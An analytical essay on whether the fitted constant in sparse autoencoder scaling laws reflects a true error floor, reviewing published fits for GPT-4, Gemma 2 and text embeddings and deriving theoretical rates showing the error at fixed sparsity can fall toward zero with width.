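# Do the fitted asymptotes of sparse autoencoder scaling curves show variance that cannot be explained?

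## Sparse autoencoders, scaling curves and three meanings of a floor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network from a few learned directions at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Some reconstruction error always remains. It shrinks as researchers add directions, and when they fit a curve to it, the best formula often includes a constant that the error approaches but never goes below. It is still unclear whether that constant describes the language model, the SAE or only the formula, partly because people call it "irreducible" and mean different things by the word.

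### Rebuilding an activation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of d numbers called the activation vector, x. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers, and Google's Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304. A single number usually means little by itself. One explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so each number is involved in many features. If only a few features are present in any one token, a method that looks for sparse combinations of features may still be able to separate them.

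SAEs are such a method. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, used a version that goes by the name TopK:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder (top line) subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix with n rows, which gives n scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder (bottom line) multiplies each remaining score by its own direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds the offset back. The n hidden units are called latents, and the n directions form the dictionary. Training uses no labels and adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many tokens, 40 billion for the largest SAE in the OpenAI study.

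The other common version is the JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes every score below that threshold. The number of active latents therefore varies from token to token, and a penalty on that number keeps the average down.

Width is n, the size of the dictionary. Sparsity is measured by the number of latents active on a token. This number is exactly k in a TopK SAE and an average, written L0, in a JumpReLU SAE. The term can be confusing because a smaller k means a sparser code.

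### Measuring what is left over

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. A bad enough SAE can score above one (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026).

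The four two-dimensional activations (4, 1), (−4, 1), (1, −4) and (−1, 2) have mean (0, 0), and their squared lengths add up to 17 + 17 + 17 + 5 = 56. Suppose an SAE with k = 1 and no offset has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. For (4, 1) the scores are 4, −4, 1 and −1. TopK keeps the 4, so the reconstruction is (4, 0) and the squared error is 1. The other three activations also lose a coordinate of size 1, so the total error is 4 and the FVU is 4/56, about 7%. Adding a fifth latent along (4, 1) would reconstruct that activation exactly and lower the FVU to 3/56, about 5%. Raising k to 2 would remove the error altogether. Pointing the original four latents along the four activations would also remove it, with the same width and k = 1. Some of the 7% therefore came from a poor choice of latents rather than from having too few, and a reader can't tell how much from the FVU alone.

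Studies normalise errors differently, so their percentages are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before computing errors, while *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's error by that token's squared length and trims the extreme tokens.

The size of a floor also depends on which variance is counted. In many models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which raises its overall score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained outside that direction. The same leftover error can therefore appear as a floor of about 0.04% or about 33%, depending on whether the denominator includes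 the dominant direction.

### A power law, and a power law with a constant

A scaling curve plots unexplained variance L against width n, the number of latents, at fixed sparsity. The simplest formula for it is a power law, L(n) = A·n^(−α). Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α·log n, a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. Each doubling of the width cuts L by the same proportion. With α = 0.25, a doubling cuts L by about 16%, and halving L takes sixteen times as many latents.

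The formula at issue adds a constant:

L(n) = A·n^(−α) + B

The term A·n^(−α) is the removable error and B is the fitted floor. The table shows an invented case with A = 1.6, α = 0.25 and B = 0.1.

| Width n | Power law alone | With the constant | Log-log slope with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.200 | 0.300 | −0.167 |
| 65,536 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.125 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.050 | 0.150 | −0.083 |
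| 16,777,216 | 0.025 | 0.125 | −0.050 |

The power law alone has a slope of −0.25 at every width. Adding the constant makes the slope −α multiplied by the removable share of the error, A·n^(−α)/L(n). As width increases, that share shrinks and the curve flattens.

Fitting a straight line to the bent curve gives an exponent that is too small. Zaher and colleagues fitted both formulas to SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and they say their own straight-line exponents are too small.

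Nobody observes B directly. In the invented example, the error at nearly 17 million latents is still 25% above the floor, and the value 0.1 comes from extending the formula past the last data point. From the third column alone, a reader could not be sure that the error levels off rather than continuing to fall ever more slowly.

A floor also depends on the sparsity k. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d, because enough active latents can reach any point in the space. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict their joint formula to small k and let A, α and B vary with k. In their fit, B falls as k rises.

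### Where the constant comes from

The constant is older than SAE scaling curves. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained networks of many sizes to predict images, video and mathematics problems piece by piece, and fitted the loss with

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the model's size, its training compute or sometimes its amount of data. They had a reason to expect L∞ to exist. The loss of such a model is a sum of two parts: the entropy of the data, which is how unpredictable the data really are, and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Scale can close the gap. It cannot touch the entropy, just as no forecaster beats even odds on a fair coin. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) puts it in the language of statistics: the floor is the loss of the best possible predictor. In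 *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) the same quantity is a property of the data alone and not of the model.

So L∞ had a meaning before anyone fitted it, provided that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data could match the data exactly, an assumption that Henighan and colleagues state openly. They could check this, because if L∞ is the entropy, a fit against model size and a fit against compute should agree on it. For small images they did, giving 3.12 and 3.13 at 8 by 8 pixels and 2.64 both times at 16 by 16. For the mathematics problems the two fits gave 0.28 and 0.14, and Henighan and colleagues suggest that a training setting called weight decay may have distorted the compute fit. Their fits for language, the standard example of unpredictable data, have no constant, because even the largest language models of the time did not allow a meaningful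 estimate of it.

Gao and colleagues adopted the term for SAEs, crediting the suggestion to Alec Radford in their contribution list, and kept it because it made the fits substantially better. The original justification does not carry over to SAEs. A language model has to guess a token it has not seen, whereas an SAE receives x and has to return x, so there is no entropy left to set a floor. Gao and colleagues write that they at first expected no constant, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They tentatively suggest that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, in the extreme case plain noise, which a dictionary learns very slowly. This guess is reasonable, but they made it after the fit to account for the result, so B is much less well justified than L∞.

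Factors other than entropy could stop the error from falling. The SAE can use only k latents per token, its encoder is a very simple function, its training is finite, and the curve may not have the shape the formula assumes. Each would produce a bend in the curve, but their consequences differ.

### What "irreducible" can mean

Zaher and colleagues change what they mean by a floor over the course of their paper. When they introduce the formula, B is variance that no dictionary can capture at a given sparsity. In their experiments on artificial data, they use the error at the largest trained width as a stand-in for the floor, but decline to equate that error with the limit. In the conclusion, they describe the floor as an error that width reduces "only slowly over the widths we can train", and leave the question of whether it persists at infinite width for later work. Their data support this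 later wording rather than the original one. Shi and colleagues are similarly careful. They treat a fitted constant as a description of the extrapolated law, not as proof of an error that every recovery method must keep. Giving these different claims different names would help.

The **floor in the limit** is the error that remains as the width n goes to infinity, if each width has the best possible dictionary and each activation has the best code with at most k active latents. It is a property of the activations. Scaling curves can refute a proposed floor but cannot establish one, because a trained SAE's error is only an upper bound on the best error at its width. Establishing a floor takes a mathematical proof, or artificial data whose best possible error is known in advance. In the four-point example the floor in the limit is zero, since each activation can have its own latent. *How Optimality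 Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that in a closely related setting, one latent per data point is an optimal solution.

The **floor of the method** is the error that an SAE with a given encoder and optimiser would keep at any width, even with unlimited training. It can be positive even when the floor in the limit is zero. The encoder is a likely cause. Classical sparse coding searches for a good code separately for each input, while an SAE produces its code in one pass, which *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes as giving up some precision to save computation. The resulting loss, called the amortisation gap, can remain even when better codes exist for the same dictionary, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains.

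Holding width and sparsity fixed while changing something else tests whether the method contributes to the error. Gao and colleagues froze the choice of active latents and re-optimised only their strengths, which reduced the error noticeably, although less for TopK than for an older design. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the input before training and added it back afterwards. The error outside that direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. Both experiments show that a trained SAE's error at a given width is partly due to the method. Neither measured the improvement across a wide range of widths, so they do not settle whether the fitted floor would change.

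The **floor in practice** is the error that remains at any width anyone could afford to train. It can exist even if the error goes to zero in the limit. For example, if the error follows a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, halving it takes about a million times as many latents, which no laboratory will pay for. Scaling curves are good evidence for this kind of floor, as long as the extrapolation is modest and the widest SAEs have finished training. Of the three floors, the floor in the limit is always the lowest and the floor in practice the highest. A positive floor in the limit therefore implies that the other two are positive, but evidence for a floor in practice is not evidence about the limit.

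Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the ambitious version of interpretability as breaking a network down completely into its variables and the programs that run on them, and they call the fitted constant a concern for that agenda. If a floor is real in the limit, wider SAEs alone cannot give a complete account of a model's activations at that sparsity. If it comes from the method, a better encoder or training recipe might. If it is an artefact of the formula, wider SAEs might be enough, though they would take more compute to train. The remaining error is substantial. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE back into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a language model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

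## Published fits and the floors they report

Only a few studies have fitted a floor to SAE error, and the later ones start from the GPT-4 fit by Gao and colleagues. Their paper gives all six coefficients of the formula, so readers can calculate the floor and how wide an SAE would have to be for its error to come close to it.

### The GPT-4 fit

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4's activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the network, because they wanted a depth with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They also trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on smaller models that share GPT-4's design.

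They drew two scaling curves. The first shows the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute, whether or not the SAE had finished learning. For the second, they trained each SAE until more tokens stopped helping, which they describe as bounding the best reconstruction their training method can reach. A constant fitted to the second curve is therefore at best an estimate of that method's error floor.

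Dead latents alone could flatten such a curve. If a growing share of latents stops activating as n rises, the effective width falls behind the nominal width. In a test on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of latents died without intervention. Gao and colleagues prevented most of this by starting each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, so dead latents probably explain little of the constant.

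The formula covers width and sparsity together:

L(n, k) = exp(a₀ + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

The coefficients for GPT-4 are a₀ = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (The original calls the first one α, a letter that stands for the width exponent here.) Fixing k turns the formula into the familiar A·n^(−α) + B. At k = 32, where ln k is 3.466, the three numbers are:

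A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = exp(0.401) = 1.49

α = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466 = 0.163

B = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = exp(−1.615) = 0.199

The fitted floor at k = 32 is about a fifth of the variance. The next table compares it with the removable error at several widths.

| Width n | Removable error | Total error | Removable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (2^14) | 0.308 | 0.507 | 61% |
| 131,072 (2^17) | 0.220 | 0.419 | 53% |
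| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 0.157 | 0.356 | 44% |
| 16,777,216 (2^24) | 0.100 | 0.299 | 33% |
| 3.4 × 10^11 | 0.020 | 0.219 | 9% |

The removable error equals the floor near 240,000 latents. It drops to a tenth of the floor only near 3.4 × 10^11 latents, about ten thousand times the width of Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE, the largest that Gao and colleagues mention. The flat part of this curve is far beyond any width that anyone has trained.

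Even the 16-million row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that width, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the fit. The series they plotted appears to stop short of a million latents. Over that range the log-log slope changes only from −0.099 at 16,384 latents to −0.072 at a million, and the estimate of B depends on that small change.

The published coefficients are rounded to two or three digits. Varying each within its rounding error changes the floor by less than 1%, but the width at which the removable error falls to a tenth of the floor could be anywhere from 2 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^11. Given the formula, the floor is well determined, and the error approaches it very slowly even at the low end of that range.

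The picture changes somewhat for denser codes, since the exponent grows with k while the floor falls.

| k | Width exponent α | Fitted floor B | Width where removable error equals B | Width where it is a tenth of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 240,000 | 3.4 × 10^11 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 130,000 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 80,000 | 2.7 × 10^9 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 56,000 | 5.6 × 10^8 |

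Each doubling of k lowers the floor by about 6%. At k = 256, the floor is still a sixth of the variance, and the curve flattens at roughly 34 times the size of the 16-million-latent SAE, which is far off but imaginable.

### A second floor for the same model

Gao and colleagues also needed a constant for their other curve, the one against training compute. That fit is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

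where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute that trained GPT-4. Here the floor is 0.09.

At a given sparsity, both curves should approach the same floor, because unlimited compute is enough to train the best SAE of any width. Yet the width formula gives floors from 0.199 at k = 32 to 0.157 at k = 512, the range of sparsities plotted. To match the compute curve's floor of 0.09, k would have to be about 360,000, far beyond the small-k range the formula is meant for. So the gap can't be explained by sparsity, whatever value the compute series used.

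Henighan and colleagues treated this kind of agreement between two fits as a sign that their constant measured something real. For GPT-4, the two fitted constants differ by a factor of about two. The compute curve is also far from flat where the data end. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, near the top of the plotted range, the removable part is still 0.147, well above the fitted floor of 0.09. Under the formula, shrinking it to a tenth of the floor would take about three billion times the compute that trained GPT-4.

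It seems safer to treat both constants as evidence that the curves bend, and to trust them much less as estimates of where the curves level off. Gao and colleagues had not expected the bend.

### Floors in the Gemma Scope SAEs

Few groups can train SAEs at this scale, so later work has relied on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Engels and colleagues used it to study layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for which the collection has SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 to about a million latents. They chose the SAEs with L0 closest to 60 and measured the error on activations from ordinary text, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Then they fitted a power law plus a constant.

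They examined what the error consists of and found that the nonlinear error, the part that no linear map of the activation predicts, stays roughly the same at every width. They drew it as a horizontal line. Their fitted curve levels off above that line, so they infer that some linearly predictable error would remain even at very large widths. This inference depends heavily on the extrapolation, and they acknowledge that the extended lines assume current trends continue. Fitting three free parameters to seven widths leaves little data for testing the curve's shape. The SAEs' L0 also varies slightly between widths, and L0 affects the error independently of width.

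Zaher and colleagues examined whether the scaling law changes from layer to layer. They used all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Of these, 312 cover the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 cover the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

The 844 SAEs are less useful for estimating a floor than their number suggests, because most layers have SAEs at only two widths (16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model, 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model). Two widths cannot determine a floor, because for any value of B below the lower of the two errors, some A and α will make the curve pass exactly through both points. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a constant only at the six layers with three or more widths (layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model).

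At each of those layers, they interpolated between the available SAEs to estimate the error at nine sparsities between 16 and 192, then fitted the same six-coefficient formula as Gao and colleagues. They ran the fit from eight starting points, including the GPT-4 coefficients, and kept the best result.

They discarded 19 of 212 data points before fitting, nine because the error rose with width and ten because the local exponent was implausible or the curve grew steeper as width increased. They argue that no curve of the form A·n^(−α) + B can behave this way, so such points must be faulty. This is reasonable if the formula is right, but in a test of the formula, the filter removes some of the evidence against it. The discarded points are few, but they cluster at the two largest widths, where the data are most informative about a floor and where it is least clear that training had finished.

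### What the six floors rank with

Zaher and colleagues base their conclusion on the ranking of the six floors and give little weight to their absolute size. They compare that ranking with two measurements of the activations at each layer.

One is intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data can vary locally. They estimate it from how much farther away each activation's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. It is roughly 15 to 26 at the six layers, far smaller than the 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions of the activation vector. The other is curvature. They measure how much of the spread of each activation's 30 nearest neighbours a flat patch misses, then repeat this with 200 neighbours. The two values would be about the same on a flat surface, but on a curved one the flat patch misses more of the spread of the larger neighbourhood.

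Within each model, layers with higher intrinsic dimension and higher curvature have higher fitted floors. The proposed explanation is that a few latents can only reach points in a flat space, so they always leave a small error when reconstructing a curved surface.

The ranking is weak evidence, however. With three layers per model, two orderings would match by chance one time in six in a single model and one time in 36 in both. The two measurements also put the layers in the same order, so the ranking can't show which measurement matters, or whether something else that varies between layers does. Zaher and colleagues report the same order at k = 32, 50, 64 and 75, but they read all four from the same fitted surface, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing states without qualification that the fitted floor tracks the geometry. The later version of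 the paper calls the ordering suggestive, which is about right.

When a fit divides a curve between a slope and a constant, an error that makes the exponent steeper tends to raise the floor too. Layer 20 of the 9B model has the lowest fitted exponent of the three layers but the highest floor, so this kind of error is unlikely to be why its floor ranks highest.

### How large the Gemma floors are

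The published exponents allow a rough estimate of how large the floors are relative to the total error. Zaher and colleagues fitted each of the six layers both with and without a constant. Let α be the exponent with the constant, α′ the exponent without it, and r the floor divided by the removable error at 16,384 latents. Going to 65,536 latents multiplies the removable error by 4^(−α) and leaves the floor alone, so the total error changes by a factor of (4^(−α) + r)/(1 + r). The fit without a constant describes the same change as 4^(−α′). Setting the two equal gives

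r = (4^(−α′) − 4^(−α)) / (1 − 4^(−α′))

At the least curved of the three 2B layers, α is 0.38 and α′ is 0.23, so r is 0.50 and the floor is about a third of the error at 16,384 latents. At the most curved, α is 0.40 and α′ is 0.12, so r is about 1.8 and the floor is nearly two thirds of the error. The floors are large and vary a lot between layers of the same small model.

We can estimate where the flat part would begin from the same numbers. At the least curved layer, the removable error falls to a tenth of the floor between 30 and 60 million latents. At the most curved layer, this happens at a little over one million, about the width of the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope. So the claim that nobody has come near the flat part holds for the GPT-4 fit but may fail for parts of Gemma, if the fitted exponents are right.

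That condition is serious because the GPT-4 formula has a width exponent of 0.18 at k = 50, so halving the removable error takes about 46 times as many latents. With the 2B exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, it takes about six times as many. Zaher and colleagues report that their exponent is within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the same relative depth, but theirs comes from a fit without a constant, and 0.18 comes from a formula that has one. When both formulas include a constant, the 2B exponents are about double the GPT-4 exponent.

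The two studies differ in their language models, SAE type, method of averaging errors and number of training tokens per width, among other things. Any of these differences could be responsible. We therefore can't assume that the floor for one family of SAEs, or the distance to it, applies to another.

### Fits that use no constant

Power laws without a constant are also common, often for practical reasons. Zaher and colleagues used one at all 68 layers because two widths per layer are too few to fit a constant as well. Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B, also has only two widths per layer, and one sparsity, so Engels and colleagues left it out of their analysis of width.

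In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted a power law without a constant term, although they had enough widths to fit one. They studied text embeddings, which give one vector per document, whereas the other studies had one per token. They used an OpenAI model to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. They then trained TopK SAEs on each set separately, with 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k from 16 to 128, and fitted L(n) = c·n^(−α) to each of the eight combinations of subject and sparsity.

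| k | Exponent, astronomy | Exponent, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

These power laws fit well without a constant term, with R² above 0.93, and so do the ones against training compute. These fits are not necessarily a counterexample to the floor.

The errors they list for each SAE allow a more direct check. The widths include two successive doublings, from 3,072 to 6,144 to 12,288. On a curve that approaches a floor, the second doubling must cut the error by a smaller percentage than the first. In five of the eight series it cut the error by a larger percentage, so those series show no sign of flattening. For computer science abstracts at k = 128, for example, the first doubling removed 10.8% of the error and the second 12.5%.

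Even if a floor existed, the embedding data would not show it. Over the same two doublings, the GPT-4 formula at k = 32 gives cuts of 7.1% and 6.9%. In the embedding data the two cuts sometimes differ by five points or more, in either direction, so a change of a quarter of a point would be undetectable. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the simpler formula because it described their data, but a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to show whether wider SAEs would level off.

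Their results do rule out a universal floor. At k = 32 and 12,288 latents, their SAEs leave about 15% of the variance unexplained, which is below the 19.9% that the GPT-4 formula gives as the limit for an SAE of any width at that sparsity. The constant therefore depends on the data, whatever it describes.

Anthropic's 2024 scaling laws for SAEs, as Gao and colleagues describe them, track a loss that combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many latents, and they do not hold sparsity fixed. As an SAE grows, training can reduce one part of that loss while increasing the other. A constant term in such a curve would mix unexplained variance with the penalty, and the absence of a constant would not show that unexplained variance goes to zero. These scaling laws are therefore not evidence for or against a floor at fixed sparsity.

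### The fits side by side

The table leaves out the Anthropic laws for that reason. Its floors are based on different definitions of error, so only the two GPT-4 rows are directly comparable.

| Study | Model | Widths | Sparsity | Form fitted | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, against width | GPT-4, one layer | Converged SAEs only; the 16-million SAE is excluded | k = 32 to 512 | Power law plus constant | 0.199 at k = 32, 0.167 at k = 256 |
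| Gao and colleagues, against compute | GPT-4, one layer | Best width for each compute budget | One curve, no dependence on k | Power law plus constant | 0.09 |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | About 16,000 to 1 million | L0 near 60 | Power law plus constant | Above the level of the nonlinear error |
| Zaher and colleagues, six layers | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Three to seven widths, up to 1 million | L0 of 16 to 192 | Power law plus constant | In the 2B model, about one third to two thirds of the error at 16,384 latents (derived from their exponents at k = 50) |
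| Zaher and colleagues, all 68 layers | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Two widths at most layers | Results mainly at L0 = 50 | Power law | None fitted |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Embeddings of paper abstracts | 3,072 to 12,288 | k = 16 to 128 | Power law | None fitted |

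## Theory: what unlimited width can do at fixed sparsity

The GPT-4 fit levels off with about a fifth of the variance unexplained for k = 32. This cannot be the true limit, because with the best possible dictionary, the error at fixed sparsity goes to zero as width grows, whatever the activations look like. But getting there can take an impractically large number of latents, so a curve may look flat while the error is still falling.

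### Why the floor in the limit is zero

One active latent is enough for the proof. We assume that the SAE's offset has removed the mean activation and that the activations have bounded norm.

1. Suppose a latent's direction makes an angle θ with the activation x. The best reconstruction along that direction is the projection of x onto it, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² sin²θ. Only the angle matters.
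2. Pick a small distance ε. Choose unit-length directions one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. This has to stop, because balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points don't overlap and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes gives at most (1 + 2/ε)^d points.
3. Every possible direction now lies within ε of a chosen one, since otherwise another would have fitted. Use the chosen directions as the latents. For any activation, sin θ is at most ε for the nearest latent, so the squared error is at most ε²‖x‖².
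4. Averaging over activations gives an error of at most ε² times the variance, so the unexplained variance is at most ε².

Since ε can be as small as we like, the floor in the limit is zero at k = 1. It is also zero at every larger k, because the best code can leave its spare latents unused. The proof needs only finite variance, not the bound on length.

With ε = 0.1, which guarantees an error below 1%, the dictionary in the proof can have up to 21^768 latents for GPT-2 small (d = 768), by step 2. That number has more than a thousand digits.

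### Whether the encoder can find the right latent

The proof assumes that something picks the nearest latent. A TopK encoder can do this if each latent has the same unit direction in the encoder as in the decoder. For an activation of length one, each score is then the cosine of the angle between the activation and the latent, so the nearest latent has the largest score. That score is also the right strength for the latent. For activations of other lengths, the length multiplies all the scores equally, so their order doesn't change.

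For larger k, TopK must use k latents even when fewer would do. In a dense enough dictionary, the k selected latents all point almost exactly along x, so dividing the encoder's weights by k makes their contributions add up to x. Gao and colleagues likewise note in a footnote that their SAEs, which start with random directions and an encoder parallel to the decoder, are optimal before any training in the limit of infinite width. They add that this initialization gets closer to optimal very slowly as width grows, and that the effect is unlikely to matter at realistic sizes.

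A JumpReLU encoder does worse when lengths vary. Suppose a latent has to switch on for some activation of length 1. With a unit-length encoder direction, its threshold can be at most 1. An activation of length 2 that is up to 60 degrees away from that direction scores at least 1, so it switches the latent on as well. If the data fill only a few dimensions, a large share of the long activations lie within that angle. Adding latents to cover the short activations more finely then turns on more latents for the long ones, and the average L0 goes over its limit. So a JumpReLU SAE can have a positive floor of the method on data whose floor in the limit is zero. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives some evidence that this happens in practice. Its ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents after about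 two per dimension when the toy data varied in length.

### How slowly the error can fall

The hardest case for a dictionary is isotropic data, which spread equally in all directions and have no structure to exploit. With k = 1, each latent serves the directions within some angle θ of it, and these make up a share of the sphere proportional to θ^(d−1). For n latents to serve every direction, n·θ^(d−1) has to stay above a constant, so θ shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d−1)). The squared error is proportional to θ², hence

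error ∝ n^(−2/(d−1))

This rate is long established in quantisation theory, which studies how well a finite set of points can approximate continuous values. By Zador's theorem, the mean squared error scales as n^(−2/m) for n points in m dimensions. An SAE has one fewer dimension to cover because it can adjust the strength of its latent.

At d = 768, halving the error takes 2^(767/2), or about 10^115, times as many latents. A dictionary of 16 million latents would still leave about 96% of the variance unexplained.

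Using several latents at once helps a great deal. The following derivation limits how much. A choice of k latents can reconstruct any point in the k-dimensional flat subspace that they span, and n latents offer (n choose k) such subspaces. The share of the sphere that lies within squared distance D of one subspace is roughly proportional to D^((d−k)/2), since a point must be close to the subspace in each of the d − k remaining directions. To cover the sphere, the subspaces need

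(n choose k) · D^((d−k)/2) ≥ constant

For large n, (n choose k) grows as n^k, so D can't fall faster than n^(−2k/(d−k)). At k = 32 and d = 768, the exponent is −64/736, or about −0.087.

| k (at d = 768) | Steepest long-run exponent | Extra width needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0026 | about 10^115 times |
| 32 | −0.087 | about 2,900 times |
| 64 | −0.18 | about 45 times |
| 128 | −0.40 | about 6 times |

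Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, state a bound of the same form and credit it to Fletcher and colleagues. With k = 32, d = 768 and 16 million latents, their version gives an error of about 25%. Akçakaya and Tarokh, in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, also derive a lower bound on the error of any dictionary, given its size and sparsity.

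Jeong and Kim also prove that good dictionaries reach the bound if their size grows exponentially with the dimension. Their construction picks the best latent for the activation, then the best latent for the remaining error, and so on. Each step multiplies the squared error by about n^(−2/d), so k steps give n^(−2k/d). A TopK encoder chooses all its latents in one pass and isn't guaranteed to do as well. On isotropic data with k = 32, Gao and colleagues' SAEs reached an exponent of only −0.04, less than half the magnitude the bound permits.

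Suppose a fifth of the variance in a model's activations were isotropic noise. At k = 32, the SAE's error on this noise would halve only after the dictionary had grown several thousandfold, even if the SAE used all its active latents on it, and they must also reconstruct the rest of the activation. The error on the noise would therefore look constant over any range of widths a laboratory could train, although it would approach zero as width grew without limit.

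### Data on a curved surface

Activations are not isotropic. Zaher and colleagues measured intrinsic dimensions of 15 to 26, which suggests that activations lie near a surface of low intrinsic dimension m. If they lie exactly on the surface, latents are needed only along it, and the rate does not depend on the ambient dimension d.

With k = 1, latents can point at spots spaced h apart on the surface, which takes a number of latents n proportional to h^(−m). Every activation is then within about h of a spot, so the squared error is at most about h², which is proportional to n^(−2/m).

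With more active latents, the SAE can use flat patches. Around any point, a smooth surface looks flat, and m + 1 latents aimed at nearby points span the flat patch that they define. What remains is the amount by which the surface bends away from the patch, which is proportional to κh², where κ is the curvature. The squared error is therefore proportional to κ²h⁴, or

error ∝ κ² · n^(−4/m)

Halving the spacing h cuts this error by a factor of 16. The line's slope depends on the intrinsic dimension, and its height on the curvature.

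| Intrinsic dimension m | Exponent with one latent | Width to halve the error | Exponent with flat patches | Width to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.13 | 180 times | −0.27 | 13 times |
| 20 | −0.10 | 1,000 times | −0.20 | 32 times |
| 26 | −0.08 | 8,200 times | −0.15 | 91 times |

These rates assume a smooth surface and an ideal encoder. The flat-patch exponents are close, perhaps by coincidence, to the exponents of 0.12 to 0.23 that Zaher and colleagues got at the three Gemma 2 2B layers when they fitted no constant.

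### Does curvature leave a permanent error?

Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that a surface's curvature leaves a residual that "does not vanish as n → ∞", even once the latents are dense on the surface. A curved m-dimensional surface has m tangent directions and can bend into as many as m(m+1)/2 others. A code with k latents can't span all of these directions at once if k is smaller than m + m(m+1)/2. That threshold is 135 for m = 15 and 377 for m = 26, so k = 50 is well below it at all six layers where they fitted a floor.

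A circle is the simplest test. It has m = 1, so the threshold is 2, and the argument predicts a permanent error at k = 1. But with n latents at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, no point is more than π/n radians from a latent. For large n the average squared error is about π²/(3n²), which goes to zero as n grows.

| Latents on the circle | Unexplained variance at k = 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
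| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

The circle is curved, the sparsity is below the threshold, and the error goes to zero. Each doubling of the width n divides the error by about four, which matches the rate n^(−2/m) for m = 1.

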